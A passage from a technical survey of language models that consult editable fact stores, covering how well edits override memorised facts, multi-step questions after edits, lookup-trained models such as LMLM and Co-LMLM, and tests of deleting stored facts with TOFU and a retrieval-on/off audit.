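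In the 2020 paper, the model answered 30% of the altered questions correctly. Verga and colleagues call this encouraging, but note that the model made nearly twice as many mistakes as on the unchanged test. Their conclusion that it is "still largely able to answer" the altered questions is hard to reconcile with a 70% failure rate.

The 2021 paper reports much better results, 54.5% and 70.3%, depending on how much else the edit removes from the store. The 54.5% comes from a "basic filter", which deletes the old triple and inserts the new one. This is what most people would mean by an edit. The 70.3% comes from a "strict filter", which also deletes every other triple that contains either the entity in the question or the old answer. If someone changed Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Paris this way, the store would lose everything else about Obama and everything about Hawaii. That makes the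 strict filter impractical for editing, but its result is useful as a rough upper bound.

The new facts in the store were the same under both filters, but the model gave the new answer 16 points more often once potentially conflicting triples were removed. Some failed edits must therefore be caused by other entries in the store, not only by the weights. For example, a question may mention two entities, and the store may still link the second one to the old answer.

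Verga and colleagues don't explain why the 2021 figures are so much higher than the 30% of 2020. They changed how long they trained the model on questions, and the test may also have changed. The 70.3% is higher than FILM's best score on the full, unaltered set of FreebaseQA questions, which was 63.3%, possibly because every altered question had a matching triple in the store, while only about three fifths of the original questions did. The rise from 30% to 54.5% is therefore weak evidence that the design improved.

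### Why contradicting is harder than adding

FILM's formula shows why the two tests differ. Let $\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{old}}$ be the vectors of the new and old answers. The new answer beats the old one when

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{old}}) \;>\; \lambda\,\mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{\text{old}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}}).$$

The left side is the store's margin for the new answer, and the right side is the margin for the old answer from the text and weights. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.3. If the model has never seen the pair of entities, its own preference for any wrong answer may be weak, say 1 point, and a store margin of 0.43 points is enough. If it has read many times that Obama was born in Hawaii, its preference may be 10 points, and the store then needs a margin of 4.3. (All these numbers are invented.)

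Verga and colleagues give essentially this explanation. The added facts were new to the model but consistent with its training text, while the replacements contradicted knowledge in its parameters, which made the mixing "much more difficult". During training, the store and the text both described the real world, so the model never had to learn which to follow when they disagreed.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) measured the same problem in models that read a passage of text before answering. They took a question such as whom the United States fought in the First World War and replaced every mention of Germany in the passage with Taiwan. They then looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. The memorization ratio summarises the result:

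$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ how often it gives the substitute. A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0.

Their main model was Google's T5, which they trained on one of two sets of questions. After training on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, it rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it returned to the original in up to 20%. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it returned to the original in up to 75%. In many other cases it gave a third answer, usually a wrong one. So when an edit fails, the model may give an answer that matches neither the old fact nor the new one.

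Part of the failure is due to the altered passages. When people checked a sample of them, they identified the substitute as the answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the right answer in original passages. This difference is too small to fully explain the results.

The ratio rose with the size of the model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, so it might be higher still in today's far larger models. But training also mattered a great deal. When Longpre and colleagues included altered passages in the training data, the model almost stopped reverting to memorized answers. It also scored 4 to 7 points better on questions of a kind it hadn't trained on. The quality of the passages retrieved during training also had a clear effect.

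### What recent work adds about conflicts

Later studies make it harder to give a single rate at which models follow supplied facts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) summarises earlier work in which whether models followed a supplied fact depended on how prominent the entity was in the training data and how the context expressed the claim. Obama is very prominent, so edits about him may be a poor guide to edits about lesser-known people.

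The kind of fact being edited also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts with one fixed answer, such as a birthplace, from facts that change over time, such as the name of a president, and facts that people dispute. The training text contains several answers for a fact that changes, so the weights may hold conflicting versions before anyone edits the store. Facts that change are the ones that most need updating, and a test on birthplaces doesn't show how well those updates would work.

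Researchers have also looked inside models for the parts that settle a conflict. A 2023 study by Yu and others identified attention heads that favour the context and others that favour memorized facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Li and others, which found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. Adjusting a single head, such as by strengthening one that favours the context, is therefore not a reliable way to make a model follow edits to its store.

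Two entries in the store can also conflict with each other, as the strict filter showed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven language models on 5,781 samples in which the supplied text contradicts itself, and all of them had trouble resolving the conflicts. Several of the conflict types they distinguish could easily occur in a store of triples. Undated entries for an old and a new president would be a temporal conflict. A store that gave Obama's birthplace as Paris but still listed the hospital in Honolulu where he was born would contain an inferential conflict, because noticing the contradiction requires knowing where Honolulu is.

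### Letting the store override the model

*Mixture-of-Memories*, by Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes a design that avoids the conflict with the weights by copying the stored answer. Its writable store holds questions with their answers instead of triples. For each new question, the system finds the most similar stored question, and a small classifier, the answer gate, decides whether to trust the match. If it does, the system mixes two sets of probabilities:

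$$p = 0.2\,p_{\text{model}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{store}}.$$

The store puts all of its probability on the next token of the stored answer, so that token gets a final probability of at least 0.8. Greedy decoding therefore reproduces the stored answer word for word, however strongly the weights favour "Hawaii". FILM and RelationLM mix vectors instead, so a strong preference in the weights can still override the stored answer.

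Lu and colleagues tested adding facts to the store with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they started with an empty store and added 200 facts that the model had got wrong. The share of questions about these facts that were answered exactly right rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and to 99.5% for Mistral. They also asked each model 200 questions that it had answered correctly before the edits, and only one of the 400 answers changed. Llama had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017, but after the edits it answered "May 11, 2018", which the system had copied from an entry for a different question.

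These are the best editing results among the designs in this section, but the test was easy. Lu and colleagues asked exactly the questions they had stored, and they say the score measures whether the system can read a fact back, not whether it can handle rewording. They also only corrected wrong answers and didn't try to replace right ones. Replacing right answers could be harder, because one of the answer gate's five inputs is the probability that the model itself gives to the first token of the stored answer. If the model gives the old answer a high probability, this input will be low, and the gate may reject the edit. The other inputs seem to be enough to overcome this when the wording matches exactly, but they may not be when the question is reworded.

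Another experiment by Lu and colleagues helps explain why learned mixing weights can fail. They connected the same full store as one of several sources among which a trained network divides the weight for each token. This improved scores on three sets of questions by only 0.75 to 1.23 points, compared with 7.87 to 8.86 points when the store bypassed the network. The network had trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, so it had learned to give the store little weight and continued to do so once the store was full. Whether a model follows an edit therefore depends on how useful the store was during training.

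The copying design also makes it easy to identify the source of an answer. When the gate accepts an entry, the system returns that entry as the answer, and a log of accepted entries would show which one it was. This makes answers much easier to interpret than an attention weight does. The drawback is that the system does nothing with the fact except repeat it.

### One fact in several places

Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Capsules*, store each fact as a triple linked to its source sentence, and write that users can add these "capsules" without retraining. Their experiments measure accuracy on questions and rates of false statements, but do not test adding, changing or removing a fact.

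The design suggests that overwriting a fact would take some care. The language model receives vectors that the system computed in advance from the triple, not the readable triple itself, and its prompt includes the original source sentence. Someone who changed Hawaii to Paris in (Obama, born in, Hawaii) would have to recompute the vectors, and the prompt would still contain a sentence saying that Obama was born in Hawaii, which would conflict with the new vectors.

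If the vectors and the source sentences in the prompt disagreed, the model might well follow the sentences. On general questions, adding the vectors to a system that already had the source sentences in its prompt raised accuracy by only 0 to 5 points, so the model seems to rely mostly on the text there. The vectors mattered more on one medical test, where they raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 13.5% to 33.3%. Ju and colleagues could test which source the model follows by editing one and leaving the other unchanged.

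### Does the country change with the birthplace?

If an edit changes Obama's birthplace to Paris, the model should also treat him as born in France and in Europe. RelationLM wrote "Paris, France" after the edit, which may show that it inferred the country, or only that it completed a familiar phrase, since the two names often occur together in text. A prompt such as "The country where Obama was born is" would be a better test, because the model would have to use the new birthplace without writing it first.

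FILM's structure makes this kind of step difficult because the model reads its fact memory only once, after the last layer, with a query computed from the question. To get from Obama to Paris and then to France, it would need a second query that depends on the result of the first. Unless the store has a separate entry for the country, the answer has to come from the weights, which still associate Obama with the United States. Verga and colleagues didn't test such questions.

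*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a test of whether edited models can answer questions that connect the new fact to others. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT could usually recall the new fact but failed most of the multi-step questions that depend on it. RippleEdits also found this weakness in weight editing.

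The same paper proposes MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and keeps all edited facts as sentences in an external memory. The language model splits the question into steps and checks each step against the memory. Asked on which continent Obama was born, it would proceed roughly like this:

| Step | Model's first answer | Closest edited fact | Answer it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Obama born? | Hawaii | Obama was born in Paris | Paris |
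| Which country is Paris in? | France | Obama was born in Paris | France |
| Which continent is France in? | Europe | Obama was born in Paris | Europe |

At each step, the model checks whether the retrieved fact contradicts its first answer. In the first row it does, so the model adopts the edit. In the other rows the retrieved fact is irrelevant to the question, so the model keeps its first answer. The edit affects the continent because the model writes out the new birthplace and uses it in its next question. MeLLo beat the weight-editing methods by a wide margin.

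The store supplies only one of the three facts in this example, and the other two come from the weights. MeLLo therefore depends on a model that can split up questions, knows the unedited facts and recognises contradictions. An error at any step spoils the final answer. A readable log of the steps would show where the error happened, although the model could have reached its answer in a different way from the steps it wrote down.

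Scores on MQuAKE also depend on how many edits the memory holds. *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments*, a 2024 paper that presents a graph-based successor called GMeLLo, describes the usual procedure. Experimenters divide the 3,000 test cases with invented facts into groups of 1, 100, 1,000 or 3,000, and store all the edits for a group at once. Retrieval is almost trivial in groups of one, because the memory holds only the edits that the question needs, while groups of 3,000 are much closer to a real store.

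The scoring is also generous. Each case has three wordings of the same question, and a method gets full credit if it answers any of them correctly. A method that had a 50% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would score 87.5%. The inflation is smaller in practice because a method tends to get all the wordings right or all of them wrong. But a user asks a question only once, so the share of individual wordings answered correctly would better measure what that user can expect.

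## Models trained to look facts up instead of memorising them

FILM often ignored edited facts because its weights had learned the old ones. A model that had never memorised Obama's birthplace would have no old answer to conflict with a new entry in its store. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the 2025 LMLM paper, describes a training method that aims to prevent this memorisation. During pre-training, the model learns to write a query wherever a fact is needed, and it is not rewarded for producing the answer from memory.

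### Writing lookups into the training text

Ordinary text contains no lookups, so Zhao and colleagues had to add them to a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. They had GPT-4o annotate about 2,000 passages by placing a lookup, made up of an entity, a relation and a value, before each fact. They then used these passages to train a cheaper annotator, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

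GPT-4o saw each passage whole, so some of its lookups relied on later text and couldn't be produced by a model that writes from left to right. To filter these out, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained another copy of Llama on annotated passages and discarded the 10% of lookups that this copy predicted worst. They then trained the annotator on the rest and used it to annotate the whole corpus.

The resulting database has 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities. The annotator could word relations freely, so there are 8.5 million different relation names, each used in about six triples on average. Free wording can also create duplicate triples, such as the same birthplace stored under both "Birthplace" and "Place of Birth". YAGO, the curated knowledge base that *KARLA* uses, has 109 million facts but only 110 relations.

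### Leaving the answer out of the loss

LMLM trains like any other language model, except that the loss skips the values that come from the database:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes the following sequence:

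| Piece of text | $m_t$ in training | Where it comes from when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | 1 | Prompt or model |
| Marker that opens a lookup | 1 | Model |
| Napoleon | 1 | Model |
| Marker between entity and relation | 1 | Model |
| Birth Date | 1 | Model |
| Marker that requests the value | 1 | Model |
| August 15, 1769 | 0 | Database |
| Marker that closes the lookup | 0 | Software |
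| August 15, 1769. | 1 | Model |

The date appears twice in the training text. The loss skips the first occurrence, so training doesn't push the weights to predict the date from "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". The loss includes the second occurrence, but the model can copy that from the first. The model therefore learns when to look a fact up, how to word the query and how to copy the answer.

This protection covers only the facts that the annotator marked. If another article gives Napoleon's birth date without a lookup, the model trains on the date as usual. The model also still needs some facts in its weights to write useful queries, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a query for a person's current team makes sense only if the person plays a team sport.

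When the model requests a value, the software turns the query into a vector and finds the stored query with the most similar vector. A query for "Napoleon, Birthday" can therefore match the entry for "Napoleon, Birth Date". If no stored query is similar enough, the software returns the word "unknown". Zhao and colleagues also tried restricting the model to queries that exist in the database. This prevents failed matches, but the 382-million-parameter model then wrote less accurate biographies.

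### What the lookups add

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs in four sizes. For each size, they also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture, on the same text but without lookups. They used three tests of factual accuracy. FactScore splits generated biographies into single statements and gives the percentage that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model has to supply the last word or name in a factual sentence, and in PopQA it answers questions about obscure people and things.

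| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The best comparison is with the ordinary model of the same size, which LMLM beats on every test. LMLM also comes close to Llama 2 on two tests and far exceeds it on PopQA, though Llama 2 had no database to consult. But a FactScore of 31.9 means that about two thirds of the statements in LMLM's biographies had no support.

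The tests also pushed LMLM to look facts up. On T-REx, the software forced a lookup at the gap. For biographies, it added 5 to the raw score of the marker that opens a lookup, which multiplies the odds of that marker by about 150. The results are therefore better evidence of what lookups achieve when the model makes them than of whether it would make them unprompted.

Raeesi and Roed tested the released model on facts from its own database. Even with every entry in place, it gave exactly the right answer only about 46% of the time. Results also varied with the form of the prompt. Across all the databases they tried, the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones was about 57% when the prompt was a text to continue, 41% when it was a direct question, and 17% when it began with worked examples. The presence of a fact in the store therefore does not reliably predict whether the model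 will state it.

### Lookups or documents?

Zhao and colleagues also compared LMLM with retrieval-augmented generation by giving GPT-2 the four best-matching 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Both models had 355 million parameters.

| System | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 with documents | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

GPT-2 with retrieved passages clearly beat LMLM on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues point out that the test's sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia can often find the exact sentence to be completed. LMLM did better on the other two tests, but GPT-2 had not been trained to use retrieved passages, while LMLM's training included lookups throughout.

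*KARLA* uses a stronger baseline. It fine-tunes existing Qwen 3 models to query a knowledge base and compares them with models given all the facts about the right entity in their prompts. On PopQA, the KARLA models scored between 79% and 81%, against 54% to 59% for the models with facts in the prompt. On FactScore there was little difference, and the prompt method was slightly ahead at three of the four model sizes, although the paper describes KARLA as better on both tests.

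KARLA's PopQA scores are also well above LMLM's best of 52.0. KARLA's designers suggest this is because Qwen 3 is a more capable starting model, and because YAGO has standardised names and fewer errors than a database extracted by a model. They also replaced ambiguous names in the questions with Wikipedia titles, which made their version of the test easier.

### What a written lookup shows

With document retrieval, people can see which passages the model received but not which sentence it was looking for. An LMLM writes down the entity and the relation it wants, and the returned value follows. Zhao and colleagues print a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura by their largest model, which includes these lookups:

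| Relation in the query | Value returned | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Yokohama | Yokohama |
| Joined Club Year | Kawasaki Frontale | 2013 |
| Manager Under Whom Became Regular Player | Japan national team | Shinji Ono |
| Competition Debut | Uruguay | 2019 Copa América |

In the last three rows, the database returned a club instead of a year, a team instead of a manager, and a country instead of a competition. The model ignored these values and wrote something that fitted the sentence. Someone who treated the lookups as citations would wrongly believe that the database names Shinji Ono as the manager.

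The mismatch is at least easy to detect, because a short program could flag every place where the text differs from the returned value. No such check is possible for facts that the model writes from its weights without a lookup, so the program would miss those. The record also doesn't explain why the model looked up a manager, or how it arrived at "Shinji Ono".

Written lookups also let readers see the steps behind a longer answer. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LMLM on 5,334 multi-step questions from a corrected version of MQuAKE. It then answered 69.6% of 1,000 held-out questions correctly from an edited database, compared with 19.3% for MeLLo. They call this an upper bound because they used the benchmark's own graph as the database.

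Failed lookups are visible too. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 T-REx examples by hand and found an exact match in 64%. In 18% the sentence gave too little context, in 10% the database had no entry, and in the rest the query was ambiguous or matched several entries. But they did not train the model to handle "unknown", so it may still output a guess.

KARLA's training covered failed queries. A failure marker replaced the answer to 10% of the training queries, so the model learned to continue from its weights when a query failed. The marker lets readers tell whether a value came from the knowledge base or was the model's guess after a failed query. In the test texts, the knowledge base supplied 22% of the tokens when it was YAGO and 13% when it was a medical graph. The model wrote the rest, including any facts it didn't look up.

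KARLA also suggests that facts may not need to stay out of the weights. Qwen's weights already hold many facts, yet KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time after its designers swapped the facts about 400 entities. To update facts, it may be enough that the model reliably requests facts and the software inserts the answers. Deleting a fact is different, because a model that falls back on its weights can still produce it.

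### Asking with a hidden state

Some queries are hard to express as an entity and a relation, and writing them out takes time. Co-LMLM, by Feldman and colleagues, replaces the written query with a vector. The model writes a single marker where a fact should go. The software uses the model's hidden state at that marker to search an index and inserts the text of the closest entry, and the model continues from there.

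To train this search, Feldman and colleagues paired every marked fact with a written question that it answers. Let $\mathbf{f}_i$ be the hidden state at the marker for fact $i$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$ the model's vector for the matching question. Training reduces

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{q}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{q}_k/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current training batch and $\tau$ is 0.07. The loss falls as the hidden state moves closer to the right question than to the others. Feldman and colleagues average this with a version that matches questions to facts, and add a quarter of the result to the usual prediction loss, which again skips the facts themselves.

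They also rebuilt the triple version with the same architecture and training settings, and with annotations for whole articles instead of only their beginnings. All the models below have 360 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA contains general trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains difficult questions with short answers.

| Test | Ordinary model | Triple version | Co-LMLM |
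|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |

Co-LMLM did much better than the triple version on every test except T-REx, where they tied. Part of the gain may come from its larger store, which holds 240 million pieces of text, compared with 145 million triples. These scores aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose original model got 50.8 on PopQA, because the prompts and lookup rules differed.

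To isolate the effect of the query, Feldman and colleagues trained another model on the same annotations but had it write its questions in words instead of using a hidden state. With web text added to the training data of both models, the one with written questions scored 7.5 on SimpleQA and Co-LMLM scored 21.7. Forming a query took 28.6 milliseconds with a written question and 2.2 with a hidden state. But the models also differed in how they searched. Co-LMLM trained its own search on millions of matched pairs, while the other model used a general-purpose program to turn its questions into vectors. A model that wrote its questions in words and had equally well-trained search might score higher than 7.5.

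Document retrieval is still competitive with Co-LMLM. An ordinary model trained on the same text and given four retrieved passages beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5 to 36.9) and T-REx (86.4 to 54.5). Co-LMLM won on PopQA (50.6 to 33.9) and SimpleQA (21.7 to 15.3), and its SimpleQA score rose to 27.8 when it also received the passages.

### Readable answers to unreadable questions

Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of Co-LMLM's PopQA answers and found 45 errors. In 32 of these, the model queried the store at the right point but retrieved the wrong text. In 12 it never queried the store for the fact it needed, and in one it retrieved the right answer but didn't use it. This is encouraging for anyone who edits the store, because the model nearly always used a correct entry once it had retrieved it.

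Forcing a lookup before each answer fixed half of the 12 missing queries. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. A forced lookup found the name. But across all of PopQA, forcing lookups corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct answers wrong.

Wrong retrievals are harder to diagnose when the model searches with a vector instead of a written query. When asked for the director of the film *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then facts about a photographic magazine. Feldman and colleagues infer that the word "photo" dominated the search. One could tell from a written query whether the model had searched for the film and received a bad match or had searched for something else, but one can't tell this from a vector.

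Co-LMLM's stored entries are also less informative than triples. Each one pairs a vector with readable text such as "1975", which isn't a statement on its own. LMLM's database stores the same year as (Havering Country Park, Opening Year, 1975). Each Co-LMLM entry links to its source document, so a person can find out what the year refers to, but they can't scan the index for facts about the park as they could with a list of triples.

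The matched questions might make up for some of this. Training places a hidden state close to the question it stands for, so one could search a list of written questions for the one nearest to a given query. That question would be an approximate translation of the query, and someone would have to test whether it predicts what the model retrieves.

### Finding errors in MemLLM

In *MemLLM*, Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues (2024) give a better idea of how useful written queries are for finding errors. They fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B. One copy reads text sentence by sentence and writes triples to a memory. The other writes text and queries the memory for either end of a triple. For instance, before naming an album by the Italian singer Tiziano Ferro, it queries the memory for what the song "Il Regalo Più Grande" is part of, and the memory returns "Alla Mia Età".

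Modarressi and colleagues measured perplexity on names that a stored relation could help to predict. They then removed sources of error one after another by supplying the correct facts, then the correct places to query the store, and finally the correct queries.

| What the model had | Perplexity on these names |
|---|---|
| No memory | 3.51 |
| 111 million triples written from Wikipedia | 2.99 |
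| Correct triples for the test articles | 2.60 |
| The same, with the right places to ask | 2.23 |
| The same, with the right queries as well | 1.36 |

Supplying the right queries made the biggest difference, so the model's main weakness was its choice of queries. The experiment relied on people being able to write and replace the queries, which would be much harder to do with hidden states.

MemLLM was also tested with 1,000 stored edits. It gave the new answer to 78% of the original questions and 76% of the reworded ones, while 97% of unrelated answers stayed the same. GRACE gave the new answer to every original question but only 2% of the reworded ones. For WISE, the figures were 70% and 67%.

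Because the memory and the queries are readable, Modarressi and colleagues could sort most of MemLLM's 216 errors by cause. In 45 cases, the edit wasn't stored in usable form. In 95, the edit was stored but the query didn't find it, and in 63, the model retrieved the edit but failed to use it. Many of these errors arose because MemLLM supports only 96 relations, and family isn't one of them. When asked which family lineage Xiao Jia belonged to, the model queried "country of citizenship" instead. The query returned the right entry, "Southern Ming Dynasty", but under a label that didn't fit the question.

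MemLLM used what it retrieved less reliably than Co-LMLM did in the PopQA sample. One possible reason is that Mistral had memorised many facts before it learned to use a memory, but the tests are too different to tell.

### Cost, scale and what stays in the weights

Training a model to look facts up takes more computation than ordinary training. Annotating the corpus for LMLM took 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than the 3.7 × 10¹⁹ it took to train the ordinary 382-million-parameter model. Training LMLM took another 6.3 × 10¹⁹, because the lookups lengthen the text. The first model therefore needed about three times as much computation as an ordinary one, although later models can reuse the annotations. LMLM also takes about twice as long to generate each token.

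The annotations contain errors, which end up in the store. Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check 790 annotations from 25 articles. About 89% marked a real fact that wasn't a duplicate, and 76% also had the right boundaries, question and answer. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts.

Researchers leave some facts in the weights on purpose. Feldman and colleagues instructed Gemini, which annotated their example documents, to skip anything an educated adult would know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Co-LMLM probably stores many of these facts in its weights, which would make edits to them less reliable. Improving accuracy doesn't require moving every fact out. When Zhao and colleagues moved only the half of the facts that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn, FactScore rose from 10.1 to 26.1, compared with 30.6 when they moved all of them. But someone who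 wants to be able to correct or delete any fact needs all of them in the store.

Other knowledge doesn't fit into triples at all, and Zhao and colleagues name books and scientific text as difficult cases.

It is also unclear whether keeping facts out of the weights harms other abilities. On five tests of language understanding, LMLM averaged 37.8% and the ordinary model 37.7%, but random guessing scores 30.7%, so models this small have little ability to lose. The largest models that either group trained from scratch this way have fewer than 400 million parameters. KARLA and MemLLM reach 8 and 7 billion parameters, but both started from models that had already memorised facts.

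## Deleting a stored fact and testing what the model still knows

If a model looks up Obama's birthplace instead of memorising it, deleting the entry should be enough to make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues both report that deletion works on a standard test of forgetting. A later audit of LMLM also found that the weights almost never supply a deleted fact, but that other entries in the store sometimes do. When researchers switch off the whole store, lookup-trained models still get many factual questions right, on some tests nearly as many as ordinary models of the same size.

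### Forgetting invented authors

The standard test is *TOFU* (2024), short for "Task of Fictitious Unlearning". It has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs on 200 invented authors, so no model can have read about them before the experiment. Experimenters train a model on all the pairs, try to make it forget some of them, and compare the result with a "retain model" trained only on the rest. If the forgetting worked, the two models should behave alike.

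The comparison relies on a truth ratio, calculated for each question $q$:

$$T(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and $A$ is a set of wrong answers made by altering it. The exponents average the probability over the tokens of each answer, so long answers aren't penalized. A ratio far below 1 means the model gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, and a ratio near 1 means it gives them about the same probability.

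A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios of the two models. For every threshold, it takes the share of questions on which each model's ratio falls below the threshold, and it finds the largest gap $D$ between the two shares. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the resulting p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality:

$$p \approx 2\exp(-n D^2),$$

where $n$ is the number of questions to forget. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as successful forgetting.

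Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the TOFU material into triples. They trained two lookup models on it, the 382-million-parameter LMLM and an existing Llama model that they had first taught to use lookups. Then they deleted the triples for 200 of the TOFU questions.

| Model | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama, nothing removed | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Ordinary Llama, retain model | 0.60 | 1.00 |
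| Ordinary Llama after unlearning with NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Llama with lookups, after deletion | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM, after deletion | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Both lookup models passed. NPO, a method that trains the weights away from the unwanted answers, also passed, but it reduced the model's utility, a combined score for questions it should still answer, while deletion did not. The lookup models' utility scores aren't directly comparable with those of ordinary models because two of the three components depend on probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues calculated for the lookup models on answers that contain lookups.

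Feldman and colleagues ran the same test on Co-LMLM. They added the invented authors to its Wikipedia store, fine-tuned the model on the questions, and deleted the entries it was supposed to forget. Co-LMLM also passed without losing utility.

### What a p-value of 0.31 leaves open

A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. With 200 questions, the p-value stays above 0.05 as long as $D$ is below about 0.136. Suppose a model behaves exactly like the retain model except that it still knows 20 of the 200 facts. Those 20 can change the shares by at most 0.10, so the p-value would be at least 0.27 and the model would pass. With fewer questions, the test can miss even larger differences. For a single author with 20 questions, $D$ could reach 0.43 and the model would still pass.

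*TOFU* checks the test itself by comparing pairs of retain models trained on different amounts of the data, using only forgotten questions that neither model had seen. The p-values range from 0.77 to 0.99, so the test doesn't usually fail models that never learned the facts. It also detects a complete failure to forget, since the model with nothing removed gets a tiny p-value. But neither result measures how much remaining knowledge the test could miss.

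The result also depends on the wording of the answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares scores based on the original answers and on paraphrases, and reports that forget quality changes significantly between them. A model could seem to have forgotten an answer in one wording and still give it a high probability in the other.

TOFU is also an unusually easy case for lookup-trained models, because GPT-4o annotated the whole dataset and Zhao and colleagues assume that the database covers everything in it. They also found that a model's error in predicting the values inside lookups fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high when the loss skipped those values. This is good evidence that skipping the values prevents the model from memorising them from the lookups. In ordinary text, however, the annotator may miss some mentions of a fact.

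A p-value also doesn't show how a model can still recall a deleted fact. If the model still names an author's birthplace after the entry is deleted, the answer may come from its weights or from another entry, and these require different fixes.

### Testing each fact with retrieval on and off

Raeesi and Roed designed their July 2026 audit to separate these sources. They tested the released 382-million-parameter LMLM in three states: store intact, fact deleted, and fact deleted with retrieval off. They deleted both the entry itself and any entry that stated the same fact under other known names for its parts. Let $o$ be the deleted answer, and let $Y_{\text{on}}$ and $Y_{\text{off}}$ be the model's answers after deletion with retrieval on and off. For each fact $f$ they define

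$$L(f) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Y_{\text{off}} = o\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad R(f) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Y_{\text{on}} = o \text{ and } Y_{\text{off}} \neq o\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$L$ is leakage from the weights. $R$ is "retrieval-mediated correctness", which counts deleted answers that the model gives only with the help of the remaining store. Averaged over many facts, $L$ and $R$ estimate how much residual knowledge comes from the weights and how much comes from the remaining store.

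The audit covered 2,038 facts in thirteen databases. One was LMLM's own, and Raeesi and Roed built the other twelve around countries, politicians and sports. They asked about each fact in six ways, including direct questions, sentences with a gap, and texts to continue, which makes 12,228 deletions in total. For each topic, they built four kinds of database:

| Database | Contents | Right answers, store intact | Right answers after deletion ($L+R$) |
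|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Each fact once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Extra entries with similar subjects but other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Extra entries that lead to the same answer by another wording | about 33% | 13.6% |
| LMLM's own | Facts extracted from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |

Leakage was only 0.11%, or about 14 of the 12,228 cases, so nearly all the right answers after deletion depended on the remaining store. The wording of the prompt made little difference. In each style, the model still gave between 6.1% and 9.9% of the deleted answers.

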